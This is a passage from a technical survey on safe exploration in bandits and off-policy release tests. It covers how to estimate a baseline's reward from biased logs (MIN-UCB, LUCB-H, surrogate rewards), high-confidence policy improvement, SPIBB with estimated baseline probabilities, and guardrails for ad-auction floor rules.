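The shared bound alone removes most of the baseline rounds when the history is varied, but it barely helps when the history contains only baseline actions, because those records contain no information about how the new actions differ from the baseline. The first tries then look very risky, and without revaluation the budget never recovers. Prefix refresh cuts baseline rounds from 91.8% to 12.1% in this case. This comparison is the more relevant one for a company whose old system never experimented.

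The fourth method, the closest to CLUCB2, played the baseline in more than 80% of rounds under both conditions. This gives some idea of how cautious CLUCB2 might be, but it isn't a test of CLUCB2 because Cheng did not reproduce its nested confidence sets.

The advantage of the shared bound also depends on the problem. In the setting behind these results, most of the uncertainty is shared because the new actions differ little from the baseline and the noise is high. Cheng also tried more varied actions with a third of the noise, again with a baseline-only history. For this comparison, the method with separate bounds could choose among all actions that passed its test. Separate bounds with revaluation gained 29.7%, almost as much as prefix refresh at 31.1%, while the shared bound without revaluation gained 4.5%. With the higher noise, separate bounds with revaluation gained 6.5%, prefix refresh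 19.8%, and the shared bound without revaluation 0.3%.

None of the methods with a safety test violated the constraint in any run. The method without one violated it in 16.4% of runs in the table's baseline-only condition. Zero failures in 256 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2% in a given setting, at 95% confidence, so the mathematical proof is the stronger evidence of safety.

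The proof and the simulations both assume that rewards are a weighted sum of the features, that the weights never change, and that the algorithm receives correct bounds on the noise and the weights. The experiments used no live traffic and stopped after 200 rounds. If the site's overall click rate fell halfway through, prefix refresh would revalue the whole history using a mix of old and new data, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

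### Nonlinear rewards and pairwise preferences

All the contextual methods described so far that handle an unknown baseline assume linear rewards. In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2024) drop this assumption and estimate each action's cost with a general prediction method, such as a neural network. Their constraint limits the system's total cost to (1 + α) times the baseline's. But they assume the company knows the baseline's expected cost in every situation, again because it has large logs, and their algorithm doesn't update its predictions after baseline rounds.

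Adapting CLUCB2's approach to this setting would be difficult. The safety requirement depends on how the baseline would have performed in exploratory rounds, when the system took other actions. The prediction method's error limit doesn't cover this, because it applies only to the total error over actions the system took. Deb and colleagues note that it is hard to keep valid confidence bounds for individual estimates when rewards can follow general patterns. A company that needs a neural network to predict its rewards therefore cannot simply switch to an unknown-baseline version of this algorithm.

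With pairwise preferences, the usual fallback yields no data, because the user is choosing between two copies of the baseline item and the choice is random. Deb and colleagues pair the baseline item with the promising item that the algorithm is least sure how to rank against it. Their safety constraint scores a pair by its better item, so this pair is safe, and the algorithm keeps learning while it falls back.

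Such comparisons also give information about the baseline's own score, which the company otherwise has to supply. Deb and colleagues suggest estimating this score during operation, as Conservative UCB and CLUCB2 do for numerical rewards, but leave this for future work. Their algorithm for linear preferences never revises the lower bound it records for each round, so it may accumulate the same kind of early debt that prefix refresh removes.

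## Combining old logs with new observations

The algorithms in the previous section learn the baseline's reward only from the rounds they play, but most companies also have a large log. They can discard the log, pool it with the new observations as if nothing had changed, or pool it while allowing for bias, the difference between the historical and current mean reward.

Suppose Zonlex has a million old visits to its usual design with a click rate of 0.50, but the rate has since fallen to 0.44. After 10,000 new visits, the new data alone give an estimate of about 0.44 ± 0.01. Pooling the old and new data gives 0.4994 ± 0.001, an interval one-tenth as wide but centered on the wrong value. Discarding the log avoids this error and has little effect on a busy site, but it can slow exploration at a small site for months.

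### Pooling as if nothing had changed

If rewards have stayed the same, the log is very useful. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) compares its algorithm, OTO, with the policy that produced the log, which for most companies is the baseline. OTO borrows the idea of a budget from Conservative UCB. It plays the action with the highest upper bound while the budget is positive, and otherwise the one with the highest lower bound, which is the safest choice on the evidence so far.

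The loss that OTO permits depends on the size of the log instead of a fixed tolerance. It is a multiple of

b = (Σ √mᵢ / m) × √(2 log(K/δ)),

where mᵢ is the number of old records of action i, m is the total and K is the number of actions. If the company doesn't fix the length of operation in advance, the total loss after t rounds is at most t(1 + 2c)b with high probability. The company chooses c, and values between 0.1 and 1 worked best in the experiments.

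For example, suppose a log records 900,000 visits to design A, with a click rate of 0.5, and 100,000 visits to design B, with a click rate of 0.6. With δ = 10⁻⁷, b is about 0.007. With c = 1, OTO may lose about 0.022 clicks per visitor, or 4% of the old policy's click rate. Four times as many records would halve this loss.

Sentenac and colleagues state a lower limit of t(1 + c)b for a period of known length. The budget formula supports that limit only at the end of the period, because the budget includes savings from future rounds. OTO can therefore lose more early on, which Zonlex could not accept.

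OTO would also fail to adjust if the baseline's reward fell. For each action, it keeps the highest lower bound it has ever computed, so new data can raise the bound but never lower it. If the log gives design A a lower bound of 0.497 and its true rate then falls to 0.44, OTO will still use 0.497 as the lower bound.

### Two environments with identical logs

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that no algorithm can use the log when it still applies and otherwise do as well as UCB, if it must find out for itself whether the log applies. Their proof uses two environments with identical logs but different best actions today.

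Suppose the log shows a click rate of 0.5 for design A and 0.4 for design B. In the first environment nothing has changed. In the second, A is still at 0.5 but B has risen to 0.6. UCB ignores the log, shows the worse design to roughly 2,500 of a million visitors in either environment, and loses about 250 clicks. A method that trusts the log could do much better in the first environment. If it shows B to only 20 visitors on average, it loses 2 clicks. The proof then works as follows:

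1. Only visits to B can reveal which environment is the real one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions, is 0.081 per visit for rates of 0.4 and 0.6. For 20 visits it is 1.62.
2. The method can make two mistakes: giving B more than half of the visitors in the first environment, or at most half in the second. By a standard inequality, the probabilities of these mistakes sum to at least ½e^(−1.62), or about 0.099.
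3. Either mistake costs at least 0.1 × 500,000 = 50,000 clicks, so the expected losses in the two environments sum to at least 4,900.
4. The first environment accounts for only 2 of those clicks. In the second, the method therefore loses about 4,900, roughly 20 times as many as UCB.

Old records have the same distribution in both environments, so even an unlimited number of them doesn't help tell the environments apart in step 1. If a method tries B more often, the proof uses a smaller rise in B, which is harder to detect.

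In the general version, the gap between the actions shrinks as the number of rounds T grows, and UCB's regret in the first environment is of order T^β log T for some β below ½. Any method that improves on this by a factor of T^ε has regret of at least order T^(1−β) in a suitable second environment. That is more than √T, while UCB's regret never exceeds √T by more than a logarithmic factor.

### What this means for a baseline estimate

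The theorem concerns regret, not the conservative constraint, so it doesn't show that a company must know how far its baseline has changed to keep its promise. Conservative UCB for an unknown baseline can keep the promise without any log. The theorem's difficult case also involves an action that the method rarely tries, whereas a conservative system usually plays its baseline often, at least early on, so a change in the baseline's reward will eventually appear in the new data.

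Until then, the company may want to use the log to narrow its confidence interval. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (Chen, Zhang and Ye, 2021) has the closest result. It combines a small randomised trial with a large set of records that may be biased, much as a company might combine a few new baseline rounds with a large log. For a single best estimate, the method is nearly as accurate as if the size of the bias were known. But without strong prior knowledge of the bias, a confidence interval that is valid whatever the bias can be shorter than the trial's own interval by at most a constant factor.

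The negative result is the relevant one here because a safety test needs an interval. Checking first whether the old and new data agree doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Zonlex has 1,000 new baseline visits, which give an interval of ±0.031, and a log that gives 0.50 ± 0.001. It uses the log's interval whenever the new average is within 0.031 of 0.50. If the true rate is now 0.52, the new average passes this check about 76% of the time, and each time the company's "95%" interval misses the true rate.

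### MIN-UCB

To benefit from the log safely, the company needs a bias bound V, an upper limit, supplied from outside the data, on how far the historical mean differs from today's. Cheung and Lyu use it in an algorithm called MIN-UCB. For an action with S old and N new observations, MIN-UCB computes two upper bounds in round t:

- from new data alone: new average + √(2 log(2t/δ)/N)
- from pooled data: pooled average + √(2 log(2t/δ)/(N + S)) + V × S/(N + S)

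It uses the smaller one and plays the action with the highest such value. The last term of the pooled bound allows for bias and shrinks as new observations make up more of the pool.

The table shows the margins MIN-UCB adds to the two averages for an action with a million old observations, when V = 0.02, δ = 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The system plays the action in every round.

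| New observations | Margin from new data alone | Pooled margin: noise | Pooled margin: bias | Pooled margin: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.156 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.054 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

At 10,000 new observations, adding the old data more than halves the margin. The margins with and without the old data are equal at about 54,000, and by 100,000 the old data no longer help. More old records would hardly change this, because nearly all of the pooled margin is the allowance for bias. Even an unlimited log would leave a margin of 0.02 at the start, and new data alone would match that after about 83,000 observations. If V were halved, matching the unlimited log would take about 360,000, so a company with a large log gains more from a tighter bias bound than from more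 records.

Clicks vary less than the rewards in this example. For any reward between 0 and 1, the noise terms are half as large, and the old data stop helping after about 15,000 visits.

A fixed δ of 0.01 applies to each round separately. For a guarantee over all rounds, Cheung and Lyu divide δ by 2Kt². For a single action, this raises the margins at 10,000 observations to 0.082 for new data alone and 0.028 for pooled data. The old data therefore reduce the margin by more when the guarantee is stricter.

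The direction of the bias also matters, because MIN-UCB compares the bounds, not just their margins. If the historical mean is 0.02 lower than today's, it pulls the pooled average down. After 100,000 new observations, the pooled upper bound is on average 0.006 above the true mean, compared with 0.018 for the bound from new data alone.

The same effect appears in the regret bound. If an action's expected reward is Δ below that of the best action, S old records of it reduce the number of tries in the bound by

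S × max(1 − ω/Δ, 0)², where ω = V + historical mean − today's mean.

With a bias bound of V = 0.02, an unchanged mean and a gap of 0.1, each old record replaces 0.64 of a new try. If the gap is 0.02 or less, old records replace none. Cheung and Lyu prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm that performs reasonably across all problems with this bias bound can save much more. In their simulations with four actions, when V was large, MIN-UCB did about as well as plain UCB, while methods that always pooled old and new data did worse.

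The saving applies only to actions worse than the best one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that records of the best action can help too. For each action, their algorithm randomly draws one plausible value based on the new data and another based on the old and new data combined. It then takes the median of these two values and the average from the new data. The method suits logs from a policy that was already good, but it still needs a bound on the logs' bias.

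### Lower and upper limits for the safety test

MIN-UCB computes only upper bounds because it is designed to find good actions. An upper bound is enough for the baseline in Conservative UCB's test, but tests like CLUCB2's also need a lower bound. For these, the company has to compute one lower bound from the new data and another from the pooled data, subtracting the same margins that MIN-UCB adds, and use the higher of the two.

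Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025) construct limits of this kind in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*. Their algorithm, LUCB-H, tries to find the best action with as few new observations as possible. It stops when one action's lower limit reaches the upper limits of all the others. They prove a separate impossibility result for this task, so LUCB-H also requires a bias bound. In simulations with five actions, it needed far fewer observations than the standard method when the historical data favoured the best action, and about as many when the data were misleading.

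The log usually tightens one limit more than the other. Suppose again that the historical mean is 0.02 below today's mean and that there are 100,000 new observations. The pooled lower limit is about 0.042 below today's mean, so the test's lower limit has to come from the new data.

If the baseline's reward depends on the situation, the bias bound has to cover all the feature weights. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) assumes a known limit V on the distance between the old and new weight vectors. The expected reward of an action with feature vector φ can then change by up to V times the length of φ. For a page with a picture and a banner, each coded as 1, this length is √2, so with V = 0.02 the expected reward can change by up to 0.028. The paper's regret bound also has a term that grows when the log covers some combination of features poorly. If the old pages always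 had both features, as in the second section's example, the bound shows no improvement over learning from scratch.

### Where a bias bound could come from

MIN-UCB cannot learn the bound V from the new data, so V has to come from other evidence. Cheung and Lyu point out that their impossibility result rules out tuning V on the new data to outperform UCB.

Zonlex could set V from its own history by comparing each quarter's click rate with the average of the preceding year and using the largest difference. With 19 such differences, the next one exceeds them all with probability 1/20, if it comes from the same process as the earlier ones. A 1% risk would require 99 differences, or about 25 years of quarterly data. The company must add this risk to the guarantee's failure probability. Past differences also give little information about new kinds of events, such as the arrival of a strong competitor.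 If the click rate has a steady trend, the company needs a forecast instead.

Experience in comparable markets can also help set V. Cheung and Lyu give the example of a company that launches a product in Singapore and has sales data from the United States. If it has launched other products in both countries, the differences between the two countries' results for those products indicate how large V should be. With only two or three earlier launches, though, the largest difference is weak evidence of an upper limit.

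A third option is to choose V by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data. Cheung and Lyu report that Chen, Shi and Pu did this in a healthcare study, where a wide range of values gave similar performance. However, a value that performs well on held-out data may not be an upper limit on future change.

### When the bound is too small

The guarantee can fail if the bias bound is too small, while a bound that is too large only wastes the log. Suppose an action's historical mean was 0.50, its mean today is 0.55, and the company still uses V = 0.02 with the other figures from the table. After 10,000 new observations, the upper limit is about 0.526. If this action is the baseline, the company underestimates its reward by 4.4%, and a system with a 10% tolerance may lose up to about 14%, by the algebra in the third section.

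New data correct this error slowly, because the method always uses the tighter limit. The pooled upper limit doesn't return to 0.55 until about 20 million new observations have been collected. The company can find the mistake much earlier by checking whether the two intervals overlap. In this example they stop overlapping after about 65,000 observations, which shows that V is almost certainly too small. Smaller errors take longer to detect, so an overlap doesn't prove that V is large enough.

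Yang and colleagues tested LUCB-H with bounds that were too small. It still performed well when they set the bound V to 0.10 or 0.15 for the inferior actions and the true difference was 0.20. When the bound was also too small for the best action, LUCB-H could do worse than the method that ignores history. These tests measured how many observations the algorithm needed, so they don't show how often its intervals missed the true means. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) also warns that underestimating the bias can make a method rely too heavily on historical data.

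### Predicted rewards instead of a bias bound

Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, avoid the bias bound by using a machine-learning model's predictions instead of pooling old rewards with new ones. The model, which may have been trained on old rewards, predicts a "surrogate reward" for every past and present visitor. For new visitors, the company also sees the actual reward.

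Suppose 1,000 new visitors see the usual design and click at a rate of 0.52. The model predicted 0.60 for them on average, but 0.59 for a large sample of earlier visitors. The new visitors therefore seem slightly keener than usual by chance, and the corrected estimate is

0.52 − (0.60 − 0.59) = 0.51.

The model's predictions are about 0.08 too high, but this error cancels because it affects both groups. The full method multiplies the correction by a factor estimated from the data, and that factor is 1 in this example.

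With a large sample of earlier visitors, the correction reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual rewards. A correlation of 0.5 improves the estimate as much as collecting a third more new visits would, and a correlation of 0.9 improves it as much as collecting about five times as many. If the predictions are useless, the method does about as well as UCB without them. Ji and colleagues prove these results for normally distributed rewards and extend them to other rewards that arrive in large batches. The method also had lower regret than UCB in tests on choosing language models and recommending videos.

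This approach still works if visitors now respond differently to the page, because all the actual rewards in the estimate are new. But the surrogate rewards of old and new visitors must have the same distribution. If phone users have become more common and the average prediction has risen by 0.01 as a result, the correction removes a real change and leaves an error of 0.01, no matter how many visitors the company observes.

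A change in the mix of visitors is easier to detect than a change in the baseline's reward, because the model can make a prediction for every current visitor, including those who see a new design. The method also needs relatively few earlier visitors, and that number grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. A busy site could therefore use only visitors from the past few weeks, which leaves the mix little time to change.

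## Comparing a replacement with the baseline before release

The algorithms described so far mix the old and new policies and correct themselves as data arrive. At many companies, engineers instead train a new policy on the baseline's log, and a manager then decides once whether to release it to everyone. No budget limits the loss if that decision is wrong, so the company has to use the log to establish before release that the new policy is good enough.

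### The release test and its shortcut

The safe test compares two confidence bounds. The company releases the new policy only if

lower bound on the new policy's expected reward ≥ upper bound on the baseline's.

A team that accepts a tolerance α multiplies the right side of the inequality by 1 − α. If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of releasing a policy that breaks the requirement is at most 5%.

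A common shortcut is to use the baseline's observed average instead of its upper bound. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) describe a release test in which the new policy's lower bound must reach a minimum performance level chosen by the user. Their proof holds for any level, but in all their experiments they set it to an empirical estimate of the initial policy's performance, so the guarantee is relative to that estimate and not to the initial policy's true performance.

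The two tests can give different results, for example on a log five times as long as the one in the first section. The old policy showed design A with probability 0.9 and design B with probability 0.1. Of 5,000 visitors, 4,500 saw A and clicked 2,250 times, and 500 saw B and clicked 300 times. The new policy would show each design half the time.

| Policy | Estimated click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
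| Baseline | 0.510 | 0.496 to 0.524 |
| New policy | 0.550 | 0.518 to 0.582 |

The shortcut releases the new policy because 0.518 exceeds 0.510. The full test rejects it because 0.518 is below 0.524.

In this case the shortcut gives the better answer. Both estimates come from the same visitors, so a lucky run of clicks raises both. We can estimate the difference directly by weighting each click by its importance weight minus 1, which is −0.44 for A and 4 for B. The estimated gain is 0.040 ± 0.028, which is enough to justify a release.

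The shortcut is riskier when the baseline figure comes from a small, separate set of records. Suppose the new policy is very slightly worse than the baseline, and its lower bound is above its true performance 2.5% of the time. If the baseline's average has the same standard error as the new policy's estimate, a company using the shortcut will release the new policy 8.3% of the time. If the baseline's standard error is half as large, the rate falls to 4.0%, and if it is a tenth as large, to 2.6%. If both estimates came from the log above and both designs had a click rate of 0.5, the rate would be only 1.3%. A company with a very large log can therefore often use the shortcut safely, as long as the log has none of the faults described in the second section.

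### Why the replacement is harder to estimate

In the example, the new policy's interval is more than twice as wide as the baseline's, although both use all 5,000 visitors. The new policy would show design B half the time, but only 500 visitors in the log saw it, each with a weight of 5. The effective sample size is roughly the number of records divided by the average squared weight, which is 2.78 here, so the 5,000 records have an effective sample size of about 1,800.

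The loss is much greater when a policy makes a series of decisions about the same person, such as which advertisement to show on each of 20 pages. The weight of the series is the product of the 20 separate weights. The table shows how much of the log remains effective as the new policy moves away from a baseline that shows B 10% of the time.

| New policy's share of B | Effective share of the log, one decision | Effective share of the log, 20 decisions |
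|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 97% | 58% |
| 20% | 90% | 12% |
| 30% | 69% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 36% | about 1 in 750 million |

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, developed a lower bound for this situation. It works as follows:

1. Scale the total reward of each logged series to lie between 0 and 1, and multiply it by the weight of the series.
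2. Use one twentieth of the log to choose a cap c.
3. In the rest of the log, replace every weighted reward above c with c.
4. Take the average of the n capped rewards and subtract a margin for chance:

average − √(2 ln(2/δ) × variance / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. A cap that is too high makes the last term large, and a cap that is too low discards real reward.

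The cap makes the lower bound much tighter. Thomas and colleagues had 100,000 series of 20 decisions from a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The weighted rewards averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was more than a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that depends on the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million for a quantity that can't be negative. With the cap, the lower bound was 0.154.

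They also tested the method on a simulator of online advertising built from a large company's website records. Over 20 decisions, the baseline got about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new policy about 0.086, or 12% more. From 2 million logged series, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, which is 0.009 below its true value. By comparison, the baseline's own average over as many series would be accurate to about 0.0004 if clicks were independent.

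With 2 million series, the new policy passed by only 0.0005. Thomas and colleagues had estimated the baseline from a million simulated series, so its uncertainty was about ±0.0005, as large as the margin. They pointed out that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify a release, and collected 3 million more series with the baseline policy. The lower bound then rose to 0.0803, a guaranteed gain of about 5%, which is much larger than the uncertainty in the baseline.

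### Items the baseline never offered

Importance weighting cannot estimate the value of an action the baseline never took. Suppose the baseline always shows design A, which has a click rate of 0.5, and the new policy would show A to 70% of visitors and a new design, C, to the other 30%. The estimate for the new policy is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, regardless of C's click rate. Thomas and colleagues show that the lower bound remains valid, because omitting nonnegative rewards can only lower the estimate. The missing data can therefore make the test reject an excellent policy, but not accept a bad one.

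A company could use a model to predict rewards for items missing from the log, based on their features, but this can be unsafe. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, using a collection of labelled documents in which documents stood in for users and labels for items. The log covered 8,000 items, and another 2,000 were new. Recommending a relevant item earned a reward with probability 0.8, and recommending any other item earned one with probability 0.2. The safety constraint required a policy to earn at least 95% of the average reward in the log.

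Two methods maximised predicted reward without a safety constraint, and one of them used deliberately cautious predictions. Both fell below the limit in all 30 runs, whether the policy that produced the log was poor, medium or nearly optimal. Their average reward was between 56% and 84% of that policy's. In a related experiment with film ratings, Kiyohara and colleagues traced such failures to a prediction model that overestimated low-quality items.

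Their own method requires the capped lower bound, computed on a separate half of the log, to exceed the limit. An extended version releases up to five policies in turn and lets later ones use the surplus from earlier ones. They also tried a naive method that follows the old policy 95% of the time and otherwise picks a new item at random. The table gives the results for logs from the poor policy and the nearly optimal one.

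| Method | Runs below the limit (poor / nearly optimal) | Reward relative to the old policy | Share of new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, no constraint | 30 of 30 / 30 of 30 | 84% / 56% | 17% / 13% |
| Cautious predictions, no constraint | 30 of 30 / 30 of 30 | 84% / 59% | 28% / 30% |
| Lower bound, one release | 0 of 30 / 0 of 30 | 109% / 104% | 9% / 1% |
| Lower bound, five releases | 0 of 30 / 2 of 30 | 103% / 97% | 11% / 2% |
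| 5% random new items | 0 of 30 / 0 of 30 | 99% / 98% | 5% / 5% |

The lower bound counts new items as earning no reward, so the method can include them only if it gains enough reward on the old ones. When the old policy is nearly optimal, there is little reward to gain, and the naive method showed more new items in that case. The naive method also needs no estimate of the baseline, because following the old policy 95% of the time secures 95% of that policy's expected reward.

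Kiyohara and colleagues treat the logged average as exact. With 500,000 records and an average reward between 0.2 and 0.8, random variation would change it by less than 0.6%, much less than the 5% tolerance. The number of runs is a bigger limitation, because zero failures in 30 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

### Choosing among several candidates

The winner's curse also affects release tests. If two candidates are each tested with a failure probability of δ, the chance of releasing a bad one can reach 2δ. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* avoids this by using one fifth of the log to search for the most promising policy and the rest to test only that policy.

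The same problem arises when a company repeats the whole process. The original paper bounded the probability of failure over k rounds by 2δ, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ. With monthly releases and δ = 5%, the bound after a year is 60%. To keep the yearly risk at or below 5%, the company would need a δ of about 0.4% for each test.

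Thomas and colleagues also tried two less strict ways to compute the lower bound. One assumes that the average weighted reward is normally distributed. The other, the bootstrap, estimates the distribution by resampling the log. Both can have error rates above δ, but they need far less data. In the car problem, an improved policy could pass under the strict bound after 900 series and sometimes passed under the bootstrap after 50. The share of wrongly approved policies stayed below 0.6% for every method, compared with the permitted 5%.

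*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the choice between candidates with the choice of a single number, a cap on how much likelier the new policy may be than the old one to take any given action. If the old policy shows design B to 10% of visitors, a cap of 2 lets the new one show it to at most 20%. The new policy nearly matches the old one when the cap is low and becomes almost unrestricted as the cap rises.

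The user sets a limit on the expected rate of harmful outcomes, such as false claims in answers to medical questions. For each cap, the method estimates this rate by reweighting the old policy's records, then adds an allowance for the limited data. It starts with the lowest, safest cap and raises it only while every cap so far has met the limit. Choosing the highest cap that appears safe would bring back the winner's curse.

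The user states the limit as an absolute rate, so this method doesn't need the baseline's expected reward. But it needs the exact probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions, and it assumes the environment has not changed. The guarantee holds only on average over possible logs, so one unlucky log can still lead to a policy that exceeds the limit. Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on medical question answering, active learning and biological sequence design. In sequence design, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on sequences that could not work.

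### When the baseline's action probabilities are unknown

A company can know its baseline's average reward without knowing how likely each decision was. Suppose call-centre staff decide which customers get a refund. The log records each decision and its outcome, so the company can easily calculate the average reward. But the log doesn't record the probability that a given caller would get a refund, which importance weighting requires.

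The baseline's action probabilities also matter for methods that copy the baseline where data are scarce. One such method is Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB). If an action appears in the data fewer than a set number of times in a given situation, the new policy must take it exactly as often as the baseline would. It may freely change the probabilities of the other actions. A variant, Soft-SPIBB, allows small departures from the baseline everywhere but limits their total, giving more weight to departures where data are scarce.

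*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates the missing probabilities by counting. If the log contains 200 calls about a certain complaint and 30 of them led to a refund, the estimated probability of a refund is 15%. For a situation that never appears in the log, the method gives every action the same probability.

Their theorem states what this costs. Suppose that, with the true probabilities, the new policy earns at most ζ less than the baseline, except with probability δ. With estimated probabilities, the permitted loss rises to

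ζ + (2R / (1 − γ)) × √((3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N)),

and the failure probability rises to δ + 2δ′. S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and N the number of independent series in the log. R is the largest reward for one decision and γ discounts later rewards, so R/(1 − γ) is the highest total that any policy could earn. The company chooses δ′.

N is the number of whole series, not single decisions, because the decisions within a series depend on each other. A million decisions from ten long series may be weak evidence of how the baseline behaves in general.

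With 50 situations, four actions, δ′ = 0.01 and 2,000 series, the added loss is 79% of the highest possible total. Reducing it to 1% would take about 12 million series. One step of the proof relies on an informal argument that two errors from the same log partly offset each other.

The estimates did much better than this in the experiments. Simão and colleagues generated random problems with 50 situations and four actions, and ran each setting 250,000 times. With about 100 series, the worst 1% of SPIBB's results were already close to those with the true probabilities, but they were worse with fewer series.

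A harder test used a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously, so the same situation never occurs twice. Simão and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the baseline's actions. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average. The table shows how often each method's new policy outperformed the true baseline across 1,000 logs of each size.

| Method | 3,000 decisions: better than baseline | 3,000 decisions: average reward | 10,000 decisions: better than baseline | 10,000 decisions: average reward |
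|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true probabilities | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB, estimated | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true probabilities | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100.0% | 3.54 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| Ordinary deep learning, no baseline | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

The missing probabilities hardly affected safety with the larger log, but with the smaller one they raised the share of Soft-SPIBB policies that failed to beat the baseline from 1% to 24%. The network's copy of the baseline was also a poor substitute with the smaller log, earning only 1.47.

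Counting logged actions recovers the baseline's rule only if the log contains the information the baseline used to choose them. If call-centre staff gave refunds to callers who sounded upset, and the log doesn't record tone of voice, more records won't reveal the rule.

### Judging both policies under the same model

The full release test can reject even an exact copy of the baseline, as Cheng's example of two identical designs showed. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) addressed this for problems in which each action affects the next situation. It starts with the set of all models compatible with the log, where each model is a possible account of how actions lead from one situation to the next.

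The standard test compares the new policy's worst result under any model with the baseline's best result under any model. Petrik and colleagues illustrate the test's flaw with two policies that differ only in their first step, which earns 1 under the new policy and 0 under the baseline. Both then reach a situation worth either +10 or −10, and the log can't show which. The new policy's worst total is −9 and the baseline's best is +10, so the test rejects the new policy even though that policy earns 1 more in either case.

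Petrik and colleagues instead subtract the baseline's performance from the new policy's under each model and look for the policy whose smallest difference is largest. The baseline always scores 0 by this measure, so the best policy scores at least 0. The same reasoning applies to Cheng's shared bound.

Their method can also combine policies. It can use new actions where the log is informative and the baseline's actions elsewhere, whereas the standard test accepts or rejects the new policy as a whole. Sometimes the best choice is random, as in this example with two possible models:

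| Choice | Total under model 1 | Total under model 2 | Smallest gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin flip between the two actions | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Neither action guarantees a gain, because each only equals the baseline under one of the models. Choosing between them by coin flip gains 0.5 on average under both models.

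The exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for large problems. Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that assumes the log shows the effects of the baseline's own actions without error. Their first reason is that the baseline usually produced the log, so there is plenty of data on its actions. Kazerouni and colleagues gave the same reason for treating the baseline's reward as known. The second reason is that errors in these effects often change both policies' results by similar amounts. The approximation performed better than standard methods on several test problems, but the proof of safety does not apply to it if the effects of the baseline's actions are uncertain.

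### Decisions with lasting effects

When actions have lasting effects, the baseline's earnings after a failed release can differ from its long-run average, even if that average is known exactly. Suppose a shop's usual policy earns 0.50 per customer per day. A new policy sends frequent discounts, and 60% of customers get used to waiting for them. Under the usual policy, these customers bring in only 0.30 each per day, and a tenth of those still waiting return to normal each day. If the shop goes back to its usual policy, it earns 0.38 per customer on the first day and returns to 0.50 only gradually. The total shortfall is 1.2 per customer, or 2.4 days of normal revenue. The old log doesn't show this shortfall, because customers never learned to wait for discounts under the usual policy.

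*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* compares four ways to state the promise in such cases:

- Comparing long-run averages ignores how much each policy earns from the current situation over the actual period.
- Comparing the rewards received is too strict, since even the best policy can fall short through bad luck.
- Comparing expected rewards over everything the learning algorithm might have done requires many runs of the algorithm, and a company sees only one.
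- The paper's own condition takes the sequence of policies that the system really used. It requires their expected total, from the original starting situation, to be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned from the same start.

If every user session starts fresh and has a fixed length, this last condition reduces to comparing the average reward per session, which a company can take from its log. Otherwise the company needs a model of how situations change. The paper's guarantee also assumes that the system can eventually reach any situation from any other, which is false if customers leave for good.

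Advertising auctions have lasting effects because advertisers have limited budgets. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) examines rules for the floor, the minimum price at which a platform sells an advertising slot. It uses a week's log of 53.3 million opportunities to bid to recalculate the outcomes under 18 alternative rules, assuming that advertisers would bid exactly as before.

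Each rule had to meet guardrails, mostly ratios to the logged baseline. It had to keep at least 98% of the ads sold, 97% of the clicks and 90% of the conversions (such as purchases), and raise revenue by at least 0.5%. The best rule raised the floor only where the bid was far above it. It increased calculated revenue by 47.7%, with a cautious estimate of 45.8%. When the same rule was applied to a later log of 10.6 million opportunities, the gain was 43.9%.

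Two of the 18 rules failed, both because they raised revenue too little. The guardrails on sales, clicks and conversions excluded none. The comparison held bids fixed, so a higher floor lost a sale only if it exceeded the bid, and these guardrails could not detect advertisers who would respond by bidding less.

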